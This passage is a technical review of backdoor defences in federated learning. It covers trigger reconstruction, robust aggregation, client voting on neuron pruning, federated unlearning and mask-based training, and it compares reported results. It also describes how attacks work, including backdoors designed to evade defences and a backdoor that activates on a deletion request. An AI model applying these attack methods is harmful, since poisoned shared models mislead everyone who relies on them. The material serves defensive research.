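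The threshold needs careful tuning. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, a threshold of 1 admitted 98.5% of honest updates and 6.8% of malicious ones. Raising it to 1.5 admitted 71.7% of the malicious updates, while lowering it to 0.5 rejected more than a tenth of the honest ones. A server that doesn't know which clients are attackers can't directly find the best value.

MASA also needs enough clean data. With 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the ASR on non-IID data was 0.8%. It rose to 6.8% with 125 images, 60.4% with 100 and almost 100% with 50. Clean accuracy stayed between 86% and 89%, so it did not reveal the failure. Images from an image generator might make up for a shortage of clean data. With 50 per class, the ASR was 1.5%, but generating them requires knowing what the clients' data looks like.

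Unlearning every client's model in every round puts a heavy load on the server in a large federation. The attackers in these tests didn't know which defence the server used, so the results don't show whether an attacker who did know could train a backdoored model that behaves like a clean one during unlearning.

### Finding the trigger and pruning its weights

DeTrigger, a defence by Lee and colleagues, is designed to keep what a malicious client's model has learned about the ordinary task. It searches each client's model for a trigger, removes the weights that respond to it and then includes the cleaned model in the average.

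The search uses the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's output. For every client and every class, the server averages these gradients over a few clean images. Features specific to one image tend to cancel out, while a trigger that works on every image remains. The server keeps the pixels with the strongest averaged gradients, puts them into the images and repeats the process to sharpen the pattern.

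Patch triggers are usually compact, so DeTrigger measures how scattered each pattern $x$ is by its total variation:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \big)$$

Four pixels with value 1 on a background of zeros have a total variation of 8 if they form a square away from the edge of the image, and 16 if they are all separate. If the pattern's total variation is low, the server treats the client's model as suspicious. It then adds the pattern to clean images and confirms the suspicion only if the model's answers change. The server also tests the remaining models with the confirmed triggers. In every model that responds to a trigger, it zeroes the weights with the largest gradients for that trigger.

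Lee and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, 25 of them malicious. Across four combinations of dataset and network, DeTrigger's pruning reduced the backdoor's success by 87% to 99% and clean accuracy by 2% to 10%. The paper's headline figure, a 98.9% reduction in the backdoor's success, is the best of the four results. DeTrigger ended with higher clean accuracy than a server that knew and excluded all the attackers, which supports the case for repairing the attackers' models instead of discarding them.

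The DeTrigger paper also reports a speed-up of 251 times over running Neural Cleanse on every client's model. One round with 50 clients took DeTrigger about 0.71 seconds, so Neural Cleanse would take about three minutes. DeTrigger is therefore fast for a method that reconstructs triggers, but not for an aggregation defence, since Multi-Krum took as long and the median took less than a quarter of the time.

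All these tests used patches as triggers. Faint patterns spread over the whole image, such as those of the Blended attack, are likely to have a high total variation and might never be flagged as suspicious. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose such a trigger deliberately. They suggest adjusting the threshold, but this might also flag more honest clients.

FLIP moves trigger reconstruction to the clients. Honest clients search the model for possible triggers and train it to resist them before sending their updates. This uses clean data the clients already have, and it should be compatible with secure aggregation because the server doesn't have to inspect any client's model. It relies on enough honest clients taking part, since malicious ones can skip these steps.

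### The strongest defences of 2025 and 2026

Several recent defences have very low reported attack success rates, but they were mostly tested against different attacks and compared with different defences, so it isn't clear which is best. One exception is Hu and colleagues' comparison of FAROS with Scope, a 2025 defence that FAROS builds on.

Scope looks for attackers whose updates differ from honest ones in only a few weights. It normalises each update and raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi$, keeping its sign. If two entries are 0.9 and 0.1, a power of 2 makes them 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger is now 81 times the smaller instead of 9 times. Differences in the largest entries then have more effect on the angles between updates. Scope uses a fixed power, while FAROS adjusts it in each round $t$:

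$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

Here $D_t$ measures how widely the updates vary in direction, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly the power falls. When the updates are similar, FAROS uses a high power to expose small differences. When they vary a great deal, as they do with non-IID data, the power stays near 1 to avoid exaggerating differences between honest clients. FAROS then averages the updates from a small group of clients that agree most closely with the others, and accepts a fixed number of updates nearest to that average.

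With 200 clients and the rare-input attack that had defeated Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, Scope reduced the ASR from 63.7% to 5.1% and FAROS reduced it to 2.7%. Both kept clean accuracy above 85%. The difference between the two is unreliable because the paper's text and results table disagree. The text gives an ASR of 4.7% for FAROS in this test. On EMNIST, the table gives 16.1% for Scope and 3.8% for FAROS, while the text gives 6.1% and 5.8%. Both defences clearly improve on Multi-Krum by either set of figures.

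Gai and colleagues combine filtering with purification in CLIP-Fed. The server clusters the clients' models, averages the ones it accepts, and then trains the shared model to agree with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This training uses artificial images, so it needs no client data. The ASR was at most about 4% in all 12 of their tests. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, removing either part of the purification raised the ASR from 2.6% to between 6% and 8% and lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points.

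CLIP-Fed often had higher clean accuracy than plain averaging, probably because the model also learned from CLIP, which had already been trained on a great many images. This makes the comparison with other defences less fair, and the approach less useful for tasks that CLIP's training data covers poorly. On CIFAR-100, another defence, FedCPA, had an ASR of at most 1.2% and clean accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than CLIP-Fed's. But against BadNets on CIFAR-10, FedCPA left an ASR of 38.4%, compared with 2.8% for CLIP-Fed.

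In *FL-PBM*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) try to remove poisoned images before local training begins. Software on each client groups the images by their main patterns of variation, leaves out highly suspicious ones and blurs moderately suspicious ones to damage any trigger. Wehbi and colleagues report that this reduces ASR by up to 95% compared with plain averaging, with clean accuracy above 90% in most experiments. A malicious client could easily switch the software off, so the researchers intend it to run in a protected area of the device's processor that the client can't alter. Even then, an attacker could change the update after training unless the training and the sending of the update are also protected.

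## Removing a backdoor from a finished federated model

If the server had no aggregation defence, or its defence missed an attacker, the finished model may contain a backdoor. The server could purify it like any other model, but most purification methods need clean reference data, and a federated server usually has little or none. The clients have plenty of data, but the attacker may be one of them. A malicious client can lie to the server about which neurons are inactive, and can plant the backdoor again when clients fine-tune the model.

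Researchers at Pennsylvania State University developed two ways around this problem. In federated pruning, clients vote on which neurons to delete, so a few dishonest voters have little influence. In federated unlearning, the server removes the influence of chosen clients without full retraining or any help from clients, using its records of the updates it received during training.

### Letting clients vote on neurons

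*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adapts Fine-Pruning, which deletes the neurons that clean images activate least. Each client runs its own images through the finished model and records the mean activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. Clients send the server only a ranking of these neurons or votes on which to prune, because the raw values could reveal something about their data and an attacker could outweigh everyone else by reporting one very large value.

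In the ranking vote, client $n$ gives neuron $i$ a rank $R_{i,n}$, where 1 is the most active. In the majority vote, the server sets the share of neurons to delete, and each client gives a neuron $V_{i,n} = 1$ to keep it or 0 to delete it. The server averages the answers of all $N$ clients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}, \qquad V_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_{i,n}$$

Suppose ten clients rank the 50 neurons in a layer. Nine honest clients rank the backdoor neuron 48th, and the attacker ranks it first. Its average rank is 43.3 instead of 48, so it would still be among the first neurons deleted. In the majority vote, it scores 0.1 instead of 0. If four of the ten clients were attackers, its average rank would be 29.2 and its vote score 0.4, which might be enough to prevent its deletion.

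The server deletes neurons in the resulting order until accuracy on a small validation set drops noticeably. If it has no validation set, it can ask the clients to test the pruned model and report its accuracy, although a malicious client could report a false drop to stop the pruning early. Since the server needs only the averages, it could in principle collect the votes through secure aggregation, but it would then need to stop clients from submitting values outside the permitted range.

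### Limiting extreme weights

Voting alone often failed when Wu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with ten clients, each holding images of only three digits. One malicious client tried to make the model read one digit as another whenever the trigger was present. Across 18 pairs of digits, the ranking vote brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% in five cases and the majority vote in seven. In all the others, the ASR stayed above 97%. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task.

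They therefore added two more steps. First, all the clients fine-tune the pruned model for about ten rounds to recover accuracy. The attackers take part too, so the ASR rises again. The server then sets to zero every weight in the last convolutional layer that lies outside the range

$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \;\le\; w \;\le\; \mu + \Delta\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. If the mean is 0, the standard deviation 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 3, the server removes weights above 0.15 or below −0.15. It starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it until accuracy suffers.

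The reasoning is that most of the neurons left after pruning support the correct label, so a backdoor needs unusually large weights to override them. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, a later version by Wu, Yang and colleagues, gives some evidence for this. Without pruning, limiting the weights reduced the average ASR to 3.2% in a network whose two convolutional layers had 8 and 16 neurons, but only to 42.5% in one with 20 and 50. The backdoor in the larger network could probably use many spare neurons with ordinary weights.

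The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. On CIFAR-10, each of the four attackers used one part of a trigger, and the tests used the whole trigger.

| Dataset | Attackers | No defence | Pruning and weight limits | Pruning, fine-tuning and weight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 of 10 | 98.3% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 8.4% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
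| Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 10 | 88.1% / 99.7% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 10 | 72.4% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 13.0% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

Fine-tuning was clearly worthwhile on the digits. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points and the ASR by almost 20 points. In the attack meant to get trucks labelled as deer, the ASR was 3.3% after pruning alone but 49.1% after the full procedure. A server without the trigger could measure only the small gain in accuracy. The paper's headline result for CIFAR-10, that the ASR fell by more than 70 points while accuracy fell by less than 2, applies only without fine-tuning.

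Wu and colleagues also compared the full procedure with Neural Cleanse, giving it the test images as clean data. Neural Cleanse left a slightly lower ASR on the digits (3.8%) but reduced accuracy to 93%. It left an ASR of 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 47.9% on CIFAR-10. The attack may have put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because it looks for a patch that works on images from every other class and these attackers targeted only one class.

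### What dishonest voters can do

An attacker who knows about the vote can rank the backdoor neurons as highly active, or train the backdoor into neurons that honest clients need. Wu and colleagues tested both attacks with 10% of clients malicious and reported almost no effect on the final result. They also tested an attacker who avoids extreme weights during training. The backdoor then depended more on dormant neurons, which the honest clients voted to delete.

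As the number of attackers among the ten clients grew, the vote stopped identifying the backdoor neurons. The full procedure removed most of the backdoor even when more than half of the clients were malicious, because the server limits the weights without relying on the clients. This test used only handwritten digits. A large group of attackers could also combine the two strategies by protecting dormant neurons in the vote and keeping their weights within the normal range. The reported experiments don't cover that combination, and there is no obvious way for either step to counter it.

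### Subtracting the attacker's updates

The second design applies when the server has identified the attacker, perhaps with a detection method that became available only after training. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) subtract that client's past updates from the model and then repair the resulting damage without help from any client. They leave identifying attackers to other methods.

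Suppose that $N$ clients with equal weight take part in all $K$ rounds, and that client $a$ sends the update $u_a^{(t)}$ in round $t$. The final model $w_K$ contains one $N$th of each of these updates, so the server calculates

$$w' = w_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K} u_a^{(t)}$$

This treats the attacker as a client that sent zeros in every round. But the other clients would have sent different updates if that had really happened. In this example with a single weight, an honest client always tries to move the weight to 1 and an attacker always tries to move it to 3:

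| | Honest update | Attacker's update | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker's updates add up to 4, so the server subtracts half of that and gets 0. If the attacker had sent zeros, the honest updates would have been 1 and 0.5, and the weight would have ended at 0.75. The server subtracts too much because the honest client's second update was already correcting for the attack. Such errors build up over many rounds and can ruin the model.

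Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the attacker's updates is guaranteed to remove the backdoor, since only those updates put it there. The argument is incomplete, because honest clients calculate their later updates from a model that already contains the backdoor. Experiments are needed to show that the backdoor is gone.

### Repairing the model by distillation

To restore accuracy, the server trains the damaged model (the student) to give the same answers as the original backdoored one (the teacher). It can use unlabelled data, because the teacher provides the answers. If $z_T(x)$ and $z_S(x)$ are the scores that teacher and student give each class for input $x$, the loss is

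$$L = \tau^2 \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_T(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_S(x)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. If the teacher scores "truck" at 6 and "car" at 2, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 4. The student therefore learns that the picture also looks somewhat like a car.

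A backdoored teacher behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so a student distilled on those inputs has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. In tests on handwritten digits, the student did not learn the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the distillation images contained the trigger.

The main experiments had data split evenly among ten clients, and the single attacker took part from the first round. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for four of the eight combinations of task and network. The second column of results is for the backdoored model after the honest clients simply continued training it.

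| Task | No defence | Continued honest training | Retraining without the attacker | After subtraction | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% / 98.9% | 99.2% / 77.2% | 98.7% / 0.3% | 93.6% / 0.1% | 98.7% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.1% / 96.2% | 84.2% / 94.3% | 84.3% / 3.8% | 32.9% / 0% | 84.8% / 2.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.7% / 96.0% | 99.7% / 86.5% | 99.6% / 0% | 11.2% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% |
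| Film reviews (text) | 92.4% / 100% | 92.2% / 100% | 92.4% / 8.9% | 91.6% / 5.6% | 92.9% / 7.5% |

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is little evidence of a successful repair when a traffic-sign network is only 11.2% accurate. The results after distillation are much better evidence, because the repaired models work as well as retrained ones and their ASR is about as low. Excluding the attacker and waiting for the model to forget the backdoor clearly doesn't work.

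Honest clients can also repair the network by continuing to train it after the subtraction. This brought VGG-16 to 84.3% accuracy with an ASR of 0.6%. Distillation avoids further communication and was faster in these tests, but the server needs suitable data. Wu and colleagues gave the server as many images or reviews as one client held, drawn from the same source as the clients' data. With ten clients, that is a tenth of their combined data, well above the 1–4% that Fenaux and colleagues allow a server. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) objected to an earlier version of this method in *Federated Unlearning*, arguing that relying on such outside data may be unrealistic, even without labels, and that privacy rules may forbid storing clients' updates.

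On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the ASR by 94.0 points, compared with 91.0 for BAERASER, 70.1 for NAD and 54.9 for federated pruning. The comparison heavily favours subtraction because Wu and colleagues gave their own method the attacker's identity as an input, while the other methods ran without this information.

Identifying only some of the attackers may not be enough. When four clients each used one part of a trigger on the digits, removing one client left the combined trigger working, and the server had to remove at least two.

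### The cost of keeping records

A server that doesn't yet know who the attackers are has to keep records for everyone. Suppose 20 clients take part in each of 300 rounds, and the model has 11 million weights of 4 bytes each, about the size of ResNet-18. One update takes up 44 million bytes, or 44 MB. Storing all of them separately requires

$$300 \times 20 \times 44\ \text{MB} = 264\ \text{GB}.$$

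Subtraction requires only the total of each client's updates, so the server can keep one running sum per client and add to it whenever that client takes part. If the 20 clients in each round come from a group of 100, the sums take up 100 × 44 MB = 4.4 GB, a sixtieth of the 264 GB needed to store every update separately. The saving depends on clients returning. If 6,000 different phones each take part once, the server needs 6,000 sums, which also take up 264 GB.

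Methods that replay the training history need the separate updates, so they can't use these sums. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes attempts to save memory by storing updates only periodically or selectively. *Federated Unlearning: A Survey on Methods, Design Guidelines, and Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that storing updates also creates a privacy problem, because the server has to link them to particular clients. Under secure aggregation, the server never sees an individual update, so it can't keep either kind of record.

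### Cheaper recovery

Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) criticise both Penn State designs in *FedUP*, because malicious clients may send the server false information in the first design, and the server may not have the extra data that the second needs. Their method needs only the client models from the latest round, about 0.9 GB in the example above. Like subtraction, it relies on another method to identify the attackers, and it assumes that most clients are honest.

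The server averages the malicious clients' models and the honest ones' models separately. It then gives each weight $j$ a score based on how much the two averages differ and how large the weight is in the shared model:

$$s_j = \big(\bar w_j^{\mathrm{mal}} - \bar w_j^{\mathrm{hon}}\big)^2 \times |w_j|$$

If the averages for a weight are 0.9 and 0.5 and its shared value is 0.6, the score is (0.9 − 0.5)² × 0.6 = 0.096. A weight with the same difference but a shared value of 0.1 scores 0.016. The server takes the honest average and sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional or fully connected layer to zero. It removes about 10% of the weights in each layer when clients have similar data, and 5% when they don't, because dissimilar data makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart. The honest clients then train the pruned model for a few more rounds. Romandini and colleagues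 report that performance on the attackers' data fell to the level of a retrained model, while performance on honest data held up.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that uses only the last ten updates from each attacker. It averages these updates and adds a small change, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on a small clean dataset. The server subtracts the result from the model while the honest clients continue training, and repeats this for about ten rounds. The honest clients then train normally.

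Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious. FedRecover, FedEraser and Crab are older methods that use stored updates to reconstruct training without the attackers.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 seconds |
| FedRecover | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 seconds |
| FedEraser | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 seconds |
| Crab | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 seconds |
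| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 seconds |

In these tests, FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than retraining and produced worse models. Zhao and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, which may understate their performance. FAUN also did well on CIFAR-10, lowering the ASR from 88.2% to 1.3% with no loss of accuracy. None of these tests shows whether the backdoor would return quickly after retraining on a few triggered images, as it did after most purification methods.

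Another way to reduce the resources needed is to make the model smaller before training starts. In the master's thesis *Pruning Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoning Attack Recovery* (deposited in 2026), Alqahtani prunes whole filters from the untrained network and later applies federated unlearning to the smaller model. Clients then have less to compute and send, and the server has less to store. The thesis reports savings of up to 99%, but the best balance of accuracy, robustness and resource use came from pruning 30–60%, where the savings are presumably smaller.

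### When the unlearning request is the attack

Federated unlearning also serves people and organisations that want their data removed, so a federation may have to accept deletion requests from its clients. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious client can exploit these requests by preparing a backdoor that has little effect during training and becomes active when the server deletes some of that client's data. In most of the paper's tests, the backdoor was weak before the deletion and worked on most triggered images afterwards, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

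Retraining from scratch without the deleted data did not help and usually activated the backdoor more strongly than approximate unlearning did, because it removed the data more completely. Using the median or trimmed mean during training didn't prevent the attack, since the backdoor became active only later. Deletion requests from honest clients did not activate it.

The attack depends on the server deleting only the data that the client selects. Removing the client's whole contribution should also remove the poisoned data, so a cautious server could respond to a partial request by removing everything from that client. The model would then lose any useful data the client had contributed, which would be a serious loss if most requests are honest.

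Other requests aim to damage the model's ordinary performance. *FedMUA* (2025) describes such an attack and proposes that the server shrink unusually large updates in the early rounds. Romandini and colleagues are concerned that attackers could repeatedly trigger recovery to disrupt training, so FedUP enforces a minimum number of rounds between unlearning operations. That limit would not stop BadFU, which needs only one request.

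## Direct comparisons in simulated federations

Researchers usually test purification methods on centrally trained networks and compare aggregation defences with one another, so their results don't show which of the two works better in a federation. A few studies have tested both in simulated federations. Their conclusions differ, partly because some purify the model during training and others do so afterwards.

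### Seven defences against one attack

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tested seven defences against F3BA, an attack it introduced. F3BA requires malicious clients to control their own training, and it adapts both the trigger and the updates to get past defences. The federation had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and used non-IID data from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet.

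| Class | Defences | Result against F3BA | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refinement | FedDF, FedRAD, federated pruning | The backdoor got past all three | Pruning caused sudden drops in accuracy |
| Robust aggregation | Bulyan, robust learning rate, DeepSight | The backdoor got past all three, but took longest against Bulyan | Bulyan excluded honest updates |
| Certified robustness | CRFL | The backdoor survived weak noise but mostly not strong noise | Strong noise cost nearly half the accuracy |

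Model refinement uses purification techniques. FedDF and FedRAD distil the clients' models into a new shared model, and federated pruning has clients vote on which neurons to remove, as in the design by Wu and colleagues. Two older attacks also succeeded against all three defences on CIFAR-10, although their effect faded on Tiny ImageNet as training continued. But the server applied these techniques during training, while the attackers were still taking part and could plant the backdoor again. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how well purification works after the last round.

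The robust learning rate compares how many clients' updates would raise each weight with how many would lower it. With 20 clients and a threshold of 8, a 15 to 5 split gives a difference of 10, so the server applies the average change. A 13 to 7 split gives a difference of only 6, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average change. Under the F3BA attack, the share of reversed weights was about the same as in plain averaging, so the comparison gave the server little information it could use against the attack. DeepSight groups clients by how their models behave and removes suspicious groups, but the groups were unstable with non-IID data.

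Bulyan changes a weight only if most of the updates that pass an initial filter change it similarly. It requires at least $4f+3$ clients to withstand $f$ malicious ones, so a federation of 20 can withstand up to four. Fang and Chen kept the server's assumed number of malicious clients at four and varied the actual number. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR after 100 rounds.

| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
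|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 66.3% / 10.4% | 26.3% / 10.0% |
| 4 of 20 | 63.3% / 61.2% | 25.7% / 92.5% |
| 6 of 20 | 61.0% / 80.9% | 22.7% / 100% |
| 8 of 20 | 56.8% / 88.9% | 19.0% / 100% |

The backdoor already worked with four attackers, the number Bulyan is supposed to withstand. However, Bulyan was designed to stop attacks that disrupt training as a whole rather than backdoors, and Fang and Chen adjusted F3BA specifically to evade it. An attacker who didn't know the server's aggregation rule might be less successful.

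CRFL limits the size of the shared model's weights, adds noise during training, and takes a majority vote among several noisy copies of the finished model. This guarantees that a sufficiently small trigger cannot change the answer. When the noise was weak, the F3BA attack had a success rate of nearly 100% against CRFL. Fang and Chen found no defence that worked without reducing accuracy, and they recommend Bulyan or CRFL to practitioners who can accept that loss.

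### Why pruning works less well on federated models

In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) planted a BadNets backdoor in two ResNet-9 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained centrally and one with FedAvg. They then pruned both finished models with CLP, which needs no data. CLP calculates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. It then deletes the channels with unusually high values, on the assumption that a backdoor has to turn a small trigger into a large response.

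Pruning was much less effective on the federated network. Lowering the ASR to about 30% required so much pruning that clean accuracy fell by about 35 points. The channels' values and the sizes of their weights each lay in a narrow range, so the backdoor channels did not stand out. Huang and colleagues call this poison-coupling.

In an invented example, five ordinary channels in a centrally trained network have values between 0.9 and 1.2, and the backdoor channel has 3.8. Deleting the channel with the highest value removes only the backdoor. In a federated network, the ordinary channels have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and the backdoor channel has 1.3. A defender who deletes channels in descending order of value loses two useful ones before she reaches the backdoor, and has no sign that she should stop there.

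Poison-coupling differs from neuron entanglement, in which a neuron serves both the main task and the backdoor, so deleting it always does harm. With poison-coupling, a backdoor channel might be harmless to delete, but the defender can't tell which one it is. Huang and colleagues don't establish the cause. Averaging may contribute, since honest clients keep adjusting the same weights as the attacker and each client has only a small share in the result. The evidence also comes from only one pruning method, one network and one attack.

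Trigger reconstruction showed a similar weakness when Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on federated CIFAR-10 models. The version of the anomaly index they used flags any class that scores below −2. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, the attacker's class scored −0.71 and escaped detection. In a clean model, a harmless class scored −2.24 and was wrongly flagged. The scores also varied between repeated runs. They suggest that federated models fit their training data less closely, which makes backdoor patterns fainter. Their test doesn't show whether retraining against the reconstructed patches for every class, which needs no detection, would still work.

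### Giving each client part of the network

If the backdoor becomes hard to find because attackers can change every weight, the server can restrict which weights each client trains. Huang and colleagues' defence, also called Lockdown, does this with a mask $m_i$ for each client $i$, which has the value 1 for weights the client may train and 0 for the rest:

1. All clients start with the same random mask, which covers a quarter of the weights.
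2. In each round, a client trains only the weights in its mask. It then drops a few of the smallest ones, and in the next round adds the same number of new ones, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data.
3. The server averages the updates as usual.
4. After the last round, the server counts how many masks include each weight, and sets a weight to zero if the count is below a threshold $\theta$.

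The last step keeps weight $j$ only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_{i,j} \ge \theta,$$

where $M$ is the number of clients. Honest clients have no triggered images, so they have little reason to keep weights that serve only the backdoor. With 40 clients and a threshold of 20, a weight in 31 masks stays. A weight in the masks of four attackers and six honest clients has a count of 10, so the server removes it.

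Huang and colleagues compared Lockdown with aggregation defences in a federation of 40 clients, four of which were malicious and had poisoned half of their data. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Similar client data | Non-IID client data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% / 66.1% | 88.8% / 86.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 90.9% / 61.7% | 88.3% / 84.6% |
| RFA | 90.8% / 83.7% | 88.3% / 90.8% |
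| Krum | 76.4% / 4.3% | 43.4% / 11.1% |
| Robust learning rate | 86.3% / 4.3% | 72.9% / 29.5% |
| Lockdown | 90.1% / 7.1% | 86.1% / 3.4% |

With non-IID data, Lockdown was the only defence that stopped the attack without a large loss of accuracy. The model trained with Lockdown correctly labelled 82.2% of triggered images, compared with 13.0% without a defence. Clients sent and received a quarter as much data, and the finished model had a quarter as many non-zero weights. Lockdown did less well on non-IID images of clothing, where the ASR was 15.6%. Its protection also weakened when 40% of the clients were malicious.

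Attackers can defeat the standard version by refusing to update their masks, which produced an ASR of 63.5% with similar data and 86.3% with non-IID data. Making all the other clients change their masks much faster brought the ASR below 5% but lowered accuracy by about one point. An attacker who knows which weights will survive the final count can hide the backdoor in them, and Huang and colleagues found no remedy for that. However, this requires information about the other clients' masks that an ordinary client doesn't have.

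These results show that pruning can work on a federated model if training has kept the backdoor separate. The comparison includes no fine-tuning or backdoor unlearning, so it doesn't establish whether Lockdown is better than other kinds of purification.

### Collecting evidence of the trigger during training

Another way to help the purifier is to record what suspicious images look like while the clients still have them. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has each client train a small image generator on its suspicious images. After training, the server uses the combined generator in place of the unknown trigger.

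In each round, the client first trains the shared model as usual. It then looks for suspicious images in two ways, one class at a time. The first uses the model's internal features. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of image $j$, $\bar h$ the average for the class and $v_1$ the direction in which the class varies most, the image's score is

$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^{\top} v_1 .$$

Triggered images share an unusual feature, so they should lie far out in the same direction. In the first test, the client flags an image if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. The second test splits the images of a class into two clusters by their activations and flags every image in the smaller cluster. The client keeps every image that either test flags.

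The client then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on these images. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a second network, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Training improves both until the generator's images resemble the real ones. The client sends the generator to the server with its update, and the server averages the generators. No image leaves the client, and since the server needs only averages, the method could in principle work under secure aggregation, unlike FLAME or FLTrust.

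When training is over, the server generates $M$ images $x_m$ and trains the shared model to give each of them the same probability for all $C$ classes. If $f(x)[k]$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$, the forgetting loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log f(x_m)[k]$$

A second term preserves accuracy on a set $R$ of clean images with their correct labels, and the total loss combines the two:

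$$L_{\mathrm{preserve}} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\log f(x)[y], \qquad L = 3\,L_{\mathrm{forget}} + L_{\mathrm{preserve}}$$

Suppose a ten-class model assigns a generated image a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each other class. Its forgetting loss is 4.15, which is multiplied by three, so it adds 12.5 to the total loss. A clean image whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. The forgetting loss is lowest, at log 10 (2.30), when every class has a probability of 0.1.

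### SCRUB-FL and its rivals

Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of which took part in each round. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned 30% of its images with patches. The three attacks used a single trigger for a single label, different triggers for different labels, and several triggers that had to appear together. The server ran ten epochs of unlearning on 1,000 generated images and 500 clean ones.

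The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over the three attacks and three shares of malicious clients.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7% / 98.4% | 96.2% / 99.1% |
| FLAME | During training | 57.0% / 67.9% | 65.2% / 47.2% |
| FLTrust | During training | 65.2% / 68.4% | 70.9% / 54.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | After training | 72.7% / 8.7% | 42.4% / 9.8% |
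| Neural Cleanse | After training | 67.0% / 12.7% | 37.3% / 8.6% |
| SCRUB-FL | During and after training | 77.9% / 4.0% | 91.2% / 3.9% |

On these figures, all three methods applied to the finished model suppress the backdoor far better than the two aggregation defences. SCRUB-FL also loses much less accuracy than its rivals, about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on traffic signs. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 hardly changed as the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 40%.

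### How fair the comparison is

The aggregation defences faced very difficult conditions. When 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, attackers make up a majority of the selected clients in about one round in ten, or roughly 30 of the 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. FLAME relies on an honest majority, so it can't be expected to work in those rounds.

FLAME also failed in an independent test with fewer attackers. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. For an attack with a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 58.2% with plain averaging and 84.2% with FLAME. Only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME rejected were malicious, so rejecting clients at random would have worked better. The weak FLAME results in the SCRUB-FL comparison are therefore plausible, although Gai and colleagues found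 an ASR below 8% in most of their tests. Multi-Krum had a much lower ASR in the benchmark, 12.2%, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. Wehbi and colleagues did not include Multi-Krum.

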